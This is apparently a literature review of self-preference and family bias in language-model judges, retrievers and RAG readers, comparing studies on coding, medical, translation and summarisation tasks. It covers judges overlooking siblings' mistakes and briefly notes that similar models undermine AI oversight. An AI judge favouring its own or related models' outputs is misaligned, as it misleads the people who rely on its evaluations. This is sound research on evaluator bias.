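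Poor judgement is a less convincing explanation for the medical results of Ansari and colleagues. A judge that ranked eight answers by guessing would place its own at 4.5 on average. Outside judges placed Claude Opus 5's answers at about 2, so guessing would have made Claude Opus 5 look biased against itself.

However, part of Opus's apparent premium could come from the other judges. When an outside judge wrongly ranks its own answer above Opus's, Opus's answer drops one place, so Opus would seem to favour itself even if its own ranking were correct. Without an independent measure of medical quality, the experiment shows that judges disagree in a self-serving direction, but not how much each is at fault. The average premium was also smaller in simulated consultations with patients (0.53 to 0.62 positions) than for single answers (1.22).

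In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae and colleagues had models judge selections instead of generated text, which removes most differences in writing style. After corrections for quality and strictness, self-preference disappeared and only a small effect in the opposite direction remained. We would expect this result if self-preference depends on something in the judge's writing. But the study can't rule out self-preference for written answers, because the task removed the features that might cause it.

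## Do judges favour other models of their own family?

A judge may unfairly favour other models in its family as well as itself. If GPT-5 overlooks mistakes in code by GPT-oss-120B, an open model also made by OpenAI, then replacing one OpenAI judge with another won't make the evaluation of OpenAI's models neutral.

### Four families judging each other

Awuni and colleagues, whose Qwen and Yi results illustrated the column contrast, give one of the clearest estimates. Models from four families answered 194 open-ended prompts from MT-Bench and two other collections. A judge from each family then compared every pair of answers in both orders, which makes 194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges = 9,312 judgements. They also tested Falcon 40B but left it out of the main results, because it declared a tie in 88.5% of its judgements and judges rarely chose its answers.

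| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other three judges | Family premium in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 | 5.6 to 11.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 | 5.0 to 10.2 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 | 5.0 to 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 | 0.7 to 6.0 |

The average premium is 6.7 points, with an interval of 5.3 to 8.4. All four families have premiums above zero, but families with better answers don't consistently have larger premiums. Gemma's is the largest, even though the panel rated its answers lower than Qwen's or Llama's.

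These figures may include some preference for a judge's own text as well as its family's. Awuni and colleagues say that no judge rated its own output, but they don't say which of a family's two sizes wrote the answers, and both sizes served as judges in different runs. If the same size wrote all the answers, the judges in one run were rating their own text. The other run would still show a family premium, because the premium was 6.7 points with the large judges and 4.6 with the small ones.

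The size of the premium depends on the details of the analysis. Across 72 versions of the analysis that varied the prompts, the judges' size and the treatment of ties, the average premium ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Leaving out the Qwen judge reduced the average from 6.7 to 3.7 points, while leaving out any other judge raised it slightly.

### What the quality controls add

Awuni and colleagues also checked whether judges favour their own family's answers because those answers are better. They fitted a regression for the odds that a judge supports an answer, then added controls for quality, length and style. Being from the same family as the model that wrote the answer raised those odds by 31% before the controls and by 35% with all of them.

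The team then had two researchers with graduate-level training in language processing compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing their source. The two agreed on 266 pairs, 248 of which the team could match to verdicts from all four judges. On those 248, adding the human verdict to the regression raised the family coefficient from 0.370 to 0.382.

The design almost guarantees these results, so they are weak evidence against quality as the explanation. Judges from both families read every pair. If Qwen's answer to a question is better than Yi's, the Qwen judge should support its own family more than usual, and the Yi judge should support its own family less than usual, by the same amount. The two effects cancel, so adding a measure of quality can hardly change the family estimate. The estimate's slight rise is normal when this kind of regression gains a useful predictor.

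The crossed design therefore already controls for quality, provided that all judges respond to it equally strongly. A judge that is more sensitive to quality will favour its own family if that family writes well. This may apply to Qwen, which wrote the answers the panel liked most and was also the judge least affected by position. If we assume that each judge's sensitivity to quality is proportional to the share of pairs on which it chose the same answer in both orders, differences in sensitivity would account for roughly 1 of the 6.7 points.

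Eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a widely used leaderboard, are smaller than 6.7 points. Awuni and colleagues caution that a family premium and a leaderboard gap are different quantities, so the premium wouldn't necessarily reorder the leaderboard.

### A regression with separate own-model and family terms

The regression by Spiliopoulou and colleagues instead uses human scores to measure quality. Its family term is zero when a judge scores its own text, so a strong preference for its own text can't be mistaken for a preference for its family's.

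The study used nine models from four developers, each as both judge and author: three Claude models (v2, 3 Sonnet and 3.5 Sonnet) and two each from the GPT, Llama 3 and Mistral families. The models answered 596 questions and summarisation requests, and the judges scored each answer on six qualities, such as completeness and faithfulness to a source.

Claude and GPT judges scored answers from other models in their own family higher than the human ratings could explain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this for both older Claude models. Llama and Mistral judges showed no such tendency. The effects are small in absolute terms, but so are the differences between models. Most average scores lay between 0.9 and 1.0 out of 1, and a gap of 0.02 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o would be about as large as the extra score judges gave their own answers.

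The equation's weakness is that it has no author effect, so it relies on the human scores to measure how good each model's answers are. If people miss some of what makes Claude and GPT answers better, every judge might rate those answers above their human scores, and the family term would absorb part of the difference. The human ratings don't rule this out. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but mainly because nearly all the scores were high. After correcting for chance, their agreement was only 0.28, where 1 is perfect.

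Spiliopoulou and colleagues tested whether human raters had missed some of the answers' quality by replacing the human scores with scores from models. They removed one family's answers and judgements from the data, then used that family's scores as the reference for the remaining models. This reference should also reflect anything in an answer that models notice and people miss. The family premiums for Claude and GPT remained substantial, which makes missed quality a less likely explanation.

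They also found that GPT-4 showed a family premium in an older dataset, HELM-Instruct, where the only other GPT model was GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Overlooking a sibling's mistakes

Pombal and colleagues used two benchmarks with objective answer keys, which neither of those experiments had. In IFEval, a program checks whether an answer follows simple instructions. In LiveCodeBench, a model writes code, and a judge predicts whether it would pass each hidden test. After filtering, 177 coding problems with 5,685 tests remained.

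The 12 models, most of them released in 2025, were three sizes of Gemma 3, three of Qwen 3, two Llama 4 models, GPT-5, GPT-oss-120B, and Claude Sonnet and Haiku 4.5. For every criterion that an answer failed, the researchers recorded whether the judge wrongly marked it as passed. They divided the judge's error rate on failures by other models in its family by its average error rate on failures by unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no family preference. Leniency alone doesn't produce a high ratio, because it raises both rates.

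On LiveCodeBench, 11 of the 12 judges had a sibling ratio above 1, with a 95% interval that excluded 1. Most of these ratios were between 1.0 and 1.7, but GPT-oss-120B's was 9.0 and GPT-5's was 11.9. On IFEval, all 12 ratios were above 1, but only three of the intervals clearly excluded 1.

The two GPT judges have very high ratios partly because they rarely make mistakes. GPT-5 wrongly passed about 22% of its sibling's failures and 2% of unrelated models' failures. Llama 4 Scout wrongly passed 81% and 68% respectively. The gap is 20 points for GPT-5 and 14 points for Scout, so the two judges differ much less by this measure than by their ratios, which are 11.9 for GPT-5 and 1.2 for Scout.

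More importantly, the ratio compares how one judge treats different authors, so it doesn't remove the author effect. Strong models make subtler mistakes, which any judge is more likely to miss. When GPT-oss-120B passes GPT-5's faulty code, it may be favouring a sibling, or the mistake may be one that Claude would also miss. Pombal and colleagues confirmed that stronger authors' failures are harder to judge. To test whether this explains the own-model ratios, they compared only pieces of code that the 12 judges found about equally hard to assess. GPT-5's own-model ratio fell from 20.2 but stayed between 7 and 15 in three of four difficulty bands. In the easiest band, GPT-5 passed none of its own faulty code. They didn't repeat this test for the sibling ratios.

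Giving judges more time to reason may not reduce their bias towards their own family. When the researchers explicitly set Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning effort on IFEval, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its sibling ratio also rose, from 1.10 to between 1.40 and 1.53.

### One small judge in a medical benchmark

HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, has no answer key for its criteria, which include tone as well as accuracy. Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges, one from each family, as a reference. This probably hides some bias, since each family's judge votes on the reference it is measured against.

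The full 12-by-12 matrix for this benchmark is published, so the author effects can be removed. Each cell shows how many points out of 100 a judge adds to or takes from an author's score, relative to the reference and that judge's usual leniency. When the equation for a judge-by-author matrix is fitted with separate terms for own text and siblings' text, judges add about 1.7 points to their own text and about 1.1 points to their siblings' text.

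Much of this comes from Gemma 3 4B, by far the least accurate of the three Gemma judges. It overrated its own answers by 10.9 points and those of the other two Gemma models by 8.5 and 5.8. Without Gemma 3 4B as judge or author, the own-model premium falls to about 0.7 points and the family premium to about −0.3. The matrix therefore provides little evidence that larger models favour their families on medical questions.

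The sibling ratios are also mixed. They were above 1 for seven of the 12 judges, below 1 for both Llama and both Claude judges, and exactly 1 for the smallest Qwen. But these ratios still include author effects, so they are less informative than the adjusted matrix.

### Does a judge's own text get more than a sibling's?

A judge that favours text because it recognises its own work should support its own text clearly more than a sibling model's. Three of the families in the LiveCodeBench experiment have just two members, which makes the comparison easy. The table shows how often each judge wrongly passed a failure. The sibling figures are the published ratios multiplied by the error rates for unrelated models.

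| Judge | Own failures | Sibling's failures | Unrelated models' failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38% | 22% | 2% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 20% | 30% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 27% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 38% | 22% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78% | 69% | 58% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79% | 81% | 68% |

Judging by its row, GPT-5 seems to treat its own code much better than its sibling's, but GPT-oss-120B also passed more of GPT-5's failures than of its own, probably because GPT-5's mistakes are harder to find. Subtracting the average of the two sibling cells from the average of the two own-text cells in each pair removes this effect. After this adjustment, judges were more likely to pass their own failures than their sibling's by about 3 points in the GPT pair, 1 point in the Claude pair and 3 points in the Llama pair. They were about 12 to 24 points more likely to pass a sibling's failures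 than those of unrelated models, though part of that gap may reflect how hard the mistakes were to spot.

The figure for the GPT pair is uncertain because two parts of the paper are inconsistent. The published ratios imply that GPT-5 was 1.7 times as likely to pass its own failures as its sibling's. A separate one-to-one comparison gives 5.5 times, and the paper does not explain the difference. Using 5.5 for GPT-5's row would raise the pair's own-model premium to about 11 points.

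Across all three benchmarks, the own-model ratio was higher than the sibling ratio in 19 of 36 cases, lower in 15 and equal in two. We would expect roughly this split if judges treated their own and their siblings' text alike.

A comparison with newer models comes from a translation benchmark. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, had each of 53 models translate English sentences into another language and back. Three judges scored how well the meaning had survived, from 1 to 5. The researchers subtracted the average of the other two judges' scores for the same translation from each judge's score, then compared the result for related and unrelated authors. On the 50 hardest sentences, they found:

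| Judge | Extra points for any model by its developer | Extra points for the identical model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.002 | +0.022 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | +0.024 | +0.031 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +0.001 | +0.036 |
| All three pooled | +0.034 | +0.035 |

Burkert and colleagues conclude from the pooled figures that a judge favours its own translations no more than those of its developer's models in general. But the pooled figure of +0.034 is larger than the figure for any of the three judges, which is impossible if it is a simple average of them. Burkert and colleagues don't explain this. The pooling may have mixed favouritism with leniency. On the full set of sentences, GPT-5.4 Mini scored translations about 0.1 points higher than the other two judges, whoever wrote them. If OpenAI's models produced a large share of the translations, the same-developer group would contain a disproportionate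 number of these generous scores.

The separate rows are therefore a better guide. In all three, the judge favoured the identical model slightly more than its developer's models. This suggests that judges have a small preference for their own model, and that only the Gemini judge also favours its family. But all these effects are tiny. Average scores on the hard sentences differed by about 1.7 points between the best and worst models.

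The task may explain why, since it leaves less room for taste than an open-ended question does. The judges were instructed to ignore differences in wording, and for most sentences they also received a statement of the meaning that the translation had to preserve. The method also measures only differences between judges, so it would miss any preference that all three share.

The medical rankings by Ansari and colleagues allow a rough comparison as well. Judges placed their family's answers 1.27 positions higher than outside judges did, but this average includes their own answers. Suppose that a judge moves its own answer up by *a* positions and its sibling's by *b*, compared with outside judges. If the family figure weights the two equally, then:

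(a + b)/2 = 1.27

The figure for own answers, 1.22, compares each judge with all seven others. One of those seven is the sibling, which also moves the answer up by *b*, so:

a − b/7 = 1.22

Solving the two equations gives a preference of about 1.4 positions for a judge's own answer and 1.2 for its sibling's. These estimates are approximate, but they suggest that these 2026 models favour a sibling's medical answers almost as much as their own.

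### Siblings may share mistakes

A judge may overlook a mistake by another model in its family because the judge would have made the same mistake. For example, two models with similar training could misinterpret a coding problem in the same way, and the judge would then accept the faulty code as correct, whoever wrote it.

A second task in M-GATE offers indirect evidence that models from the same family make similar mistakes. Linguists wrote sentences in 30 languages to test whether models can spot grammatical errors, and kept only those that fooled at least two of five chosen models, including Grok 4.1 Fast. Two later models, Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3, were not used in the selection, but sentences selected using Grok 4.1 Fast lowered their scores too. The five also included models from Google and OpenAI, yet scores for those families hardly changed, so the degree to which models share mistakes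 varies by family.

Roytburg and colleagues dealt with this problem for a judge's own text by comparing the judge's wrong answers with identical wrong answers from other models. The same test would work for other models in the judge's family. Pombal and colleagues didn't match mistakes this way, so we can't tell from the LiveCodeBench results how much of the family premium is favouritism rather than shared error.

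### Where the family premium is weak or absent

*PRIMEAPE* suggests that judges favour related models most on criteria that depend on taste. It collected human preferences on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, with separate verdicts on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. After adjustment for the preferences of people and control judges, the judge favoured the related model in nine of 12 pairings, particularly on naturalness and overall quality. If judges were equally likely to favour or disfavour a related model, nine or more of the 12 would favour it about 7% of the time. The 12 pairings also include both sibling models and cases where the judge and author are the same model.

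Shared mistakes can't easily explain a preference on naturalness, since there is no fact to get wrong. But the contrast with the other criteria may partly reflect that people saw differences in naturalness more often. They called a tie in 38% of naturalness comparisons, compared with 72% for truthfulness and 95% for safety.

In the clearest contrary result, Żatuchin found a shortfall of 2.2 points when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged each other's text. This seems to conflict with the positive GPT results of Spiliopoulou and colleagues, who also tested GPT-3.5 but paired it with GPT-4o. The difference may come from the tasks, since one experiment asked models to choose a product or film and the other asked them to score the quality of an answer. Żatuchin tested only one pair of models from the same family, so the shortfall could also be due to chance. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories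 via Reinforcement Learning* also found only small premiums, in mixed directions.

Llama judges show the weakest family premiums overall. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found none for Llama 3, Awuni and colleagues found their smallest premium for Llama 3.1, and both Llama 4 judges had ratios below 1 on HealthBench. But the Llama 4 judges did favour each other on LiveCodeBench, with ratios of 1.2, so a weak premium is probably not a fixed trait of the family.

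The main studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the size of the premium:

| Study | Judges | Task | What counts as a family | Control for quality | Family effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awuni and colleagues | Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2, Yi 1.5 | Choosing between open-ended answers | Two sizes of one release | Other judges' verdicts on the same answers | +3.4 to +8.4 points |
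| Spiliopoulou and colleagues | Nine models from 2024 or earlier | Scoring answers and summaries | Developer | Human scores | Positive for Claude and GPT, none for Llama and Mistral |
| Pombal and colleagues, LiveCodeBench | 12 models, mostly from 2025 | Deciding whether code passes tests | Related models from one developer | Test results | Ratio of 0.9 to 1.7 for most judges, 9.0 and 11.9 for the GPT pair |
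| Pombal and colleagues, HealthBench | The same 12 models | Checking medical answers against criteria | Related models from one developer | Majority vote of five judges | About +1.1 points, or −0.3 without Gemma 3 4B |
| Burkert and colleagues | GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Scoring translations from 1 to 5 | Developer, including the judge's own model | The other two judges' scores | −0.002 to +0.024 points |
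| *PRIMEAPE* | 12 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Choosing between answers in seven languages | Same model or same family | Human choices and control judges | Positive in 9 of 12 pairings |
| Ansari and colleagues | Eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol | Ranking medical answers | Developer, including the judge's own model | Outside judges' rankings | +1.27 positions |
| Żatuchin | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Choosing between model and human text | Developer | Other judges' choices | −2.2 points |

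The larger premiums tend to come from open-ended answers and from code that judges can't run. The weakest results come from translations with a stated target meaning and from texts that describe a given item. Only two of these studies tested models from 2026, and both counted a judge's own text as part of its family's, so it is unclear how much current judges favour the other models in their family.

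### When lineage crosses company lines

All of these studies assume that models from different developers are unrelated, which may not be true. Developers often train a new model on text written by an existing one, and the new model learns to imitate the older model's style. If the older model later serves as a judge, it may favour the new model's text for the same reasons that it favours its own, even if another company made the new model.

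Li, Sun and colleagues call this problem "preference leakage" in their 2026 paper of that name. According to Pombal and colleagues' summary of the finding, judges can favour the output of models trained on synthetic data that the judges generated. A developer that trains a model on a judge's text and then reports that judge's scores may therefore unintentionally overstate how good the model is. Using another model from the judge's family might not help, since it may share the judge's preferences.

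Leakage can also make a family premium look too small. Suppose a judge favours its sibling's text by 6 points, and three outside judges rate the same text. If the sibling trained on text by one of those outside judges, that judge might favour the sibling's text by 3 points. The outside average then rises by 1 point, and the measured family premium falls from 6 points to 5. If all four families had trained on each other's text, much of the premium could look like a preference shared by every model.

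Developers don't always disclose what they trained their models on, but other details can reveal a connection between models. Burkert and colleagues measured how models from 12 developers split text into tokens. Mistral's models and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 gave identical figures in every language, and the researchers think they probably share a lineage. A study that grouped models by developer would treat the two as unrelated. But a shared way of splitting text doesn't prove that one model trained on the other's output.

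Instead of grouping models by developer, researchers can measure how similarly they behave. Awuni and colleagues cite a 2025 paper, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, which found that judges favour models that function like them. On this view, a shared developer is only a rough sign of similarity. In Awuni and colleagues' own data, a general measure of stylistic similarity didn't predict which answers a judge would support, but it wasn't designed to detect details such as the use of lists or hedging.

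When a judge overrates a supposedly unrelated model by an unusual amount, the two models might also have a hidden connection. In the HealthBench matrix, Gemma 3 4B overrated GPT-oss-120B by about 5.8 points more than the author and judge effects predict, which is larger than most of the premiums within families. The two models may share a source of training data, or Gemma 3 4B may be an erratic judge because it is small.

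## Do search and retrieval systems show the same pattern?

Many search tools now answer a question in two stages, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. First, a retriever ranks documents by how relevant they seem to the question. Then a language model, called the reader, writes an answer from the top few. Some of the documents are by people and others by language models. The retriever could favour either kind when it ranks documents, and so could the reader when it selects claims for its answer.

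### Retrievers that rank model-written text higher

A neural retriever converts questions and passages into lists of numbers and ranks highest the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. It writes no text of its own to favour, but it can still favour model-written text in general, which researchers call "source bias". *Perplexity Trap* (2025) credits Dai and colleagues with discovering this bias by showing that common neural retrievers tend to rank model-written passages above human-written ones. Dai and colleagues also built Cocktail, a benchmark that adds model-written counterparts to the human texts in existing retrieval tests.

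*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) found that the bias depends on the retriever's training data. Training on MS MARCO, a popular human-written collection of search queries and passages, consistently produced a preference for model-written text, and training on model-written collections strengthened it. But training on NQ320K, another human-written collection, shifted retrievers towards human text, and training on a third, SciFact, had no consistent effect.

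The study doesn't explain why human-written collections have such different effects. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) proposes that retrievers learn a shortcut from training data that marks which passages are relevant to a question. If the relevant passages also tend to be more polished, for example, a retriever may learn to rank polished text higher, and model-written text is usually polished.

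Other researchers attribute source bias to similarities in design between retrievers and language models, or to how predictable model-written text is. None of these explanations requires the retriever and the model that wrote the text to come from the same developer. To test whether family matters, researchers would have to take retrievers built on several developers' models and run each one on passages written by all of those models.

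### Four readers and their own wrong passages

Such a matrix exists for readers. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2, all from 2023. For each factual question, they took the top-ranked Wikipedia passage and had a model write a passage of similar length from the question alone.

The reader first answered each question from each passage separately. The researchers kept only questions where each answer appeared in its passage and exactly one answer was right. They then showed the reader both passages in random order and checked which of the two answers it repeated. This let them infer which passage it had favored without asking it to judge them.

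When a reader's own passage was wrong and the retrieved one was right, the reader answered correctly only 15% to 22% of the time, even though it had answered the same questions correctly from the retrieved passage alone.

Part of this preference comes from how the passages were prepared. The retrieved passages were cut off at about 100 words, often mid-sentence, while the generated ones were complete short texts. When the researchers cut generated passages out of longer texts, readers relied on them less, even if the cut came at the end of a sentence. The generated passages also resembled the questions more closely.

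Tan and colleagues then gave every reader passages by all four models. They measured each reader's preference as:

(G − R) / (G + R)

Here G is the share of answers that match the generated passage, and R is the share that match the retrieved one. A reader that always follows the generated passage scores 1, and one that always follows the retrieved passage scores −1.

Żatuchin applied the equation for judge-by-author matrices to the questions where the retrieved passage was right. The own-model premium was +0.148 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.296; p = 0.042, the lowest possible value with four models). When the equation included a separate family term, readers scored 0.203 higher for their own passages and 0.163 higher for a sibling's than for the other family's. The family term had a p-value of 0.17, and there were only two families.

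These figures aren't shares of choices, so they look larger than the premiums in the data from Laurito and colleagues. On the scale used there, a difference of 0.148 is about 7 percentage points. The table gives both scales. Its last column repeats the calculation for a narrower set of questions, using shares that Tan and colleagues published:

| Who wrote the generated passage | Average score, all questions | Share of traceable answers that follow it | Same share, reader's unaided answer matches neither passage |
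|---|---|---|---|
| The reader itself | 0.595 | 80% | 79% |
| The reader's sibling | 0.555 | 78% | 77% |
| A model from the other family | 0.393 | 70% | 72% |

Readers therefore followed a sibling's wrong passage almost as often as their own.

### Authorship or agreement?

As with the film summaries in the data from Laurito and colleagues, the models wrote these passages from memory, so a model that follows its own passage may do so only because it agrees with the content. One question in the experiment is what the Allies in the First World War called the German defences known as the Siegfried Line. The retrieved passage correctly gives the Hindenburg Line, while a generated passage gives the Westwall. A model that has learned the wrong name might follow any passage that uses it, whoever wrote it. Other models in its family may have learned the same wrong name, so the family term has the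 same problem.

Tan and colleagues tried to remove this effect by asking each reader the questions without any passage and keeping only those where its answer matched neither passage. On these questions (last column of the table), the gap between a reader's own passages and the other family's shrinks from 10 points to 7. The own-model premium falls from 0.148 to 0.104 and is no longer significant at the usual 0.05 level. Swapping the two Llama readers gives a larger premium than the true pairing, so the true pairing ranks second of 24 (p = 0.083).

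Agreement on the answer therefore seems to explain only part of the premium. However, the filter compares only final answers, and the rest of a passage may still fit what its author has learned. Each cell of the matrix also has its own set of questions, because a question qualified only if that cell's reader and author disagreed with the retrieved passage in the required way. The filtered sets range from 342 to 1,018 questions, and some of the differences between cells could come from the questions themselves.

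To reduce this problem, researchers can have models reword existing passages instead of writing from memory.

### Rewording the same facts

*LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B to paraphrase 2,000 human-written passages. Both models then rated the originals and both sets of paraphrases from 1 to 5, using one prompt to rate a passage's quality and another to rate how suitable it was for answering a particular question.

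Under the quality prompt, both models rated their own paraphrases above the human originals, which Chen and colleagues call self-preference. But they rated each other's paraphrases above the originals too. These are the averages for one of the two datasets, Natural Questions:

| Judge | Human text | GPT-3.5's text | Llama 2's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4.00 | 4.13 | 4.19 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.70 | 3.91 | 3.94 |

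Both judges rated Llama's text highest. Their ratings averaged 4.035 for their own text and 4.05 for the other model's text, so they showed a general preference for model-written text but no extra preference for their own. The other dataset, MS MARCO, gives the same result.

The suitability prompt affected the two models' general preference for model-written text differently. GPT-3.5's preference nearly disappeared, with model-written text scoring at most 0.09 points above human text. Llama 2's preference fell on MS MARCO but roughly doubled on Natural Questions, to between 0.44 and 0.56 points. The paper's title therefore describes GPT-3.5 better than Llama 2. The own-model premium under this prompt was about 0.05 points on both datasets, a tiny difference on a five-point scale.

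In a second experiment, each model answered a question from two passages, and the researchers recorded which passage it used. When each of the two models had written one of the passages, they used their own 49% of the time on average, on both datasets. Those figures combine pairs where both passages were true with pairs where both were false.

The results look very different when only the pairs of false passages are counted. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 chose its own false passage over Llama's 63% of the time, and Llama chose its own over GPT-3.5's 68% of the time. A shared preference for one model's writing can't explain this, because each model favoured its own. Agreement with the answers in the passages might explain it. The two models also invented the false answers, and if each model's passages contained its own inventions, it may have found those answers more plausible.

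The models rejected their own false passages much more often in this experiment than in the one by Tan and colleagues. Given a true human passage and a false one of their own, they used the human passage 67% to 81% of the time. This is probably because they wrote the false passages by paraphrasing a human text into which the researchers had inserted a false answer, whereas Tan and colleagues had models write passages directly from the question.

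A smaller test supports this explanation for GPT-3.5. When the competing passage had been written from a question and its answer, GPT-3.5 chose it 86% of the time on Natural Questions and 75% on MS MARCO. Llama showed no consistent preference for such passages, choosing them 38% and 57% of the time, respectively.

### Do readers do better with their family's text?

Chen and colleagues tested no sibling models, so their results can't show whether family matters. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues tested this with newer models in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines* (2026). They gave reader models five Wikipedia pages for each of 2,391 questions and made sure that at least one page contained the answer. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B each rewrote the pages in four ways. The readers were two siblings of these rewriters, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, and two unrelated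 models, Qwen 3.5 9B and Mistral Nemo 12B.

The table shows how many percentage points more accurate each reader was with Gemma's version than with Llama's:

| Type of rewriting | Gemma reader | Llama reader | Qwen reader | Mistral reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of each section | +2.3 | +8.1 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| Short summary focused on the question | −1.9 | −3.7 | −3.3 | +0.7 |
| Paraphrase | −1.3 | 0.0 | −0.7 | +2.2 |
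| List of facts | 0.0 | +0.2 | +1.3 | +1.2 |

Averaged over the four rows, accuracy was 0.7 points lower with text from the reader's own family than with the other family's. The Gemma reader's figures would be higher than the Llama reader's if readers benefited from their own family's text, but this is true in only one row. The Llama reader did far worse with Llama's section summaries than with Gemma's.

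Ross and colleagues explain most of the differences by whether the rewritten text still contained the answer. Gemma's section summaries were longer than Llama's and kept the answer more often (97.8% of the time versus 94.4%). The two models' short summaries kept it about equally often, so something else must explain why three of the four readers did better with Llama's short summaries. Family preference can't explain it, because the Qwen and Gemma readers were among the three.

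But this experiment measures how useful a text is to the model reading it, not whether that model favours it. One model rewrote all five pages in a set, so the reading model never had to choose between text from its own family and text from another. It could answer equally well from either and still favour its own family's text when the two disagreed.

### Do search engines share their preferences?

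Website owners have reason to care whether one version of a page will suit every AI search engine. In *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) built three simple engines on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Each engine answered questions using five web pages and cited its sources.

To learn an engine's preferences, the researchers scored how prominent each page was in the answer, based on how much of the answer cited it and how early. For every question, they took the two pages with the largest difference in prominence. A Gemini model explained why the engine had probably preferred the more prominent page and turned the explanation into general rules. A larger Gemini model then merged thousands of these rules into a short list and removed anything specific to a question.

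The researchers labelled each rule with keywords and compared the engines' lists for a set of research questions. Gemini and GPT shared 15 of the 19 keywords that appeared on either list (79%), and Claude shared 16 of 19 with each of them (84%). The shared rules include citing credible sources, stating the conclusion first and using clear headings. The rules varied more with the type of question than with the engine. Gemini's rules for shopping questions overlapped by only 35% to 40% with its rules for the two general sets.

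All of these rules describe features of a text rather than who wrote it, so they can show that engines favour similar features, but not whether an engine also favours its own family's writing.

The overlap may also be too high, because Gemini models wrote the rules for all three engines. The instructions given to those models suggested reasons to consider, such as completeness, structure and conciseness, so the lists may partly reflect Gemini's usual description of a good web page. A transfer test is better evidence of shared preferences. Pages rewritten to the Gemini engine's rules also became more prominent in the GPT and Claude engines, although each engine's own rules worked best. Żatuchin puts the extra benefit of engine-specific rules at 1% to 8%.

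The rewriting results are more direct evidence about authorship. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote one of the five pages for each research question, which raised that page's prominence score from about 20% to 44% in the Gemini engine, 35% in the GPT engine and 31% in the Claude engine. The Gemini engine also showed the largest gain on the other two question sets. The larger gains could come from a preference for its own family's text or from a stronger response to any improvement in a page.

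A second rewriter, a small Qwen model, produced gains in the same order, which favours the simpler explanation. But Qwen had learned the task from Gemini's rewrites, so it may also have picked up Gemini's style. Having GPT and Claude models rewrite the same pages would distinguish between the two explanations.

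## Do models recognise their own text, and does that cause the preference?

A model judging text could favour its own without recognising it. Panickssery and colleagues argued in 2024 that recognition is at least part of the cause, and their experiment is still the main evidence for this.

### Two questions about the same summaries

The experiment used 2,000 news articles with human-written summaries, drawn from two collections, XSum and CNN/DailyMail. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 also summarised every article. Each model then compared one of its own summaries with one by another model or a person. In one test it had to identify its own summary, and in the other it had to choose the summary it preferred. The scores below are the model's confidence in its own summary as the answer, averaged over both orders of the two summaries, so guessing would give 0.5.

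| Test and articles | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, XSum | 0.672 | 0.535 | 0.514 |
| Recognition, CNN | 0.747 | 0.481 | 0.505 |
| Preference, XSum | 0.705 | 0.582 | 0.511 |
| Preference, CNN | 0.912 | 0.431 | 0.505 |

GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were close to chance. All three models were best at distinguishing their own summaries from those written by people. Llama 2 couldn't distinguish its summaries from those of either GPT model, and GPT-3.5 had trouble distinguishing its own from GPT-4's.

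Differences in summary quality could explain much of this pattern. In a comparison by Panickssery and colleagues, 20 people preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time. If every model labelled the better summary as its own, GPT-4 would seem good at recognising its own summaries and Llama 2 would seem bad at it.

Quality is a weaker explanation for the preferences. GPT-4 favoured its own summaries much more strongly than people did. The researchers also report that when two models judged their own summaries against each other's, the scores they gave their own added up to more than 1. So on at least some articles, each model preferred its own summary to the other's, which a shared view of quality can't explain.

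### Training a model to recognise itself

To find out whether recognition causes the preference, the researchers changed how well the models recognised their own text. They further trained (fine-tuned) GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on a small set of examples. Each example showed two summaries of an article and identified the one the model had written. The researchers then measured the models' preference again on articles not used in training.

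They also trained versions of both models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one. The table shows some of the results for GPT-3.5 after training and testing on CNN articles:

| What GPT-3.5 learned to choose | Recognition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Its own summary, 10 examples | 0.587 | 0.487 |
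| Its own summary, 500 examples | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| The more readable summary | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| The longer summary | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| The summary with more vowels | 0.176 | 0.171 |

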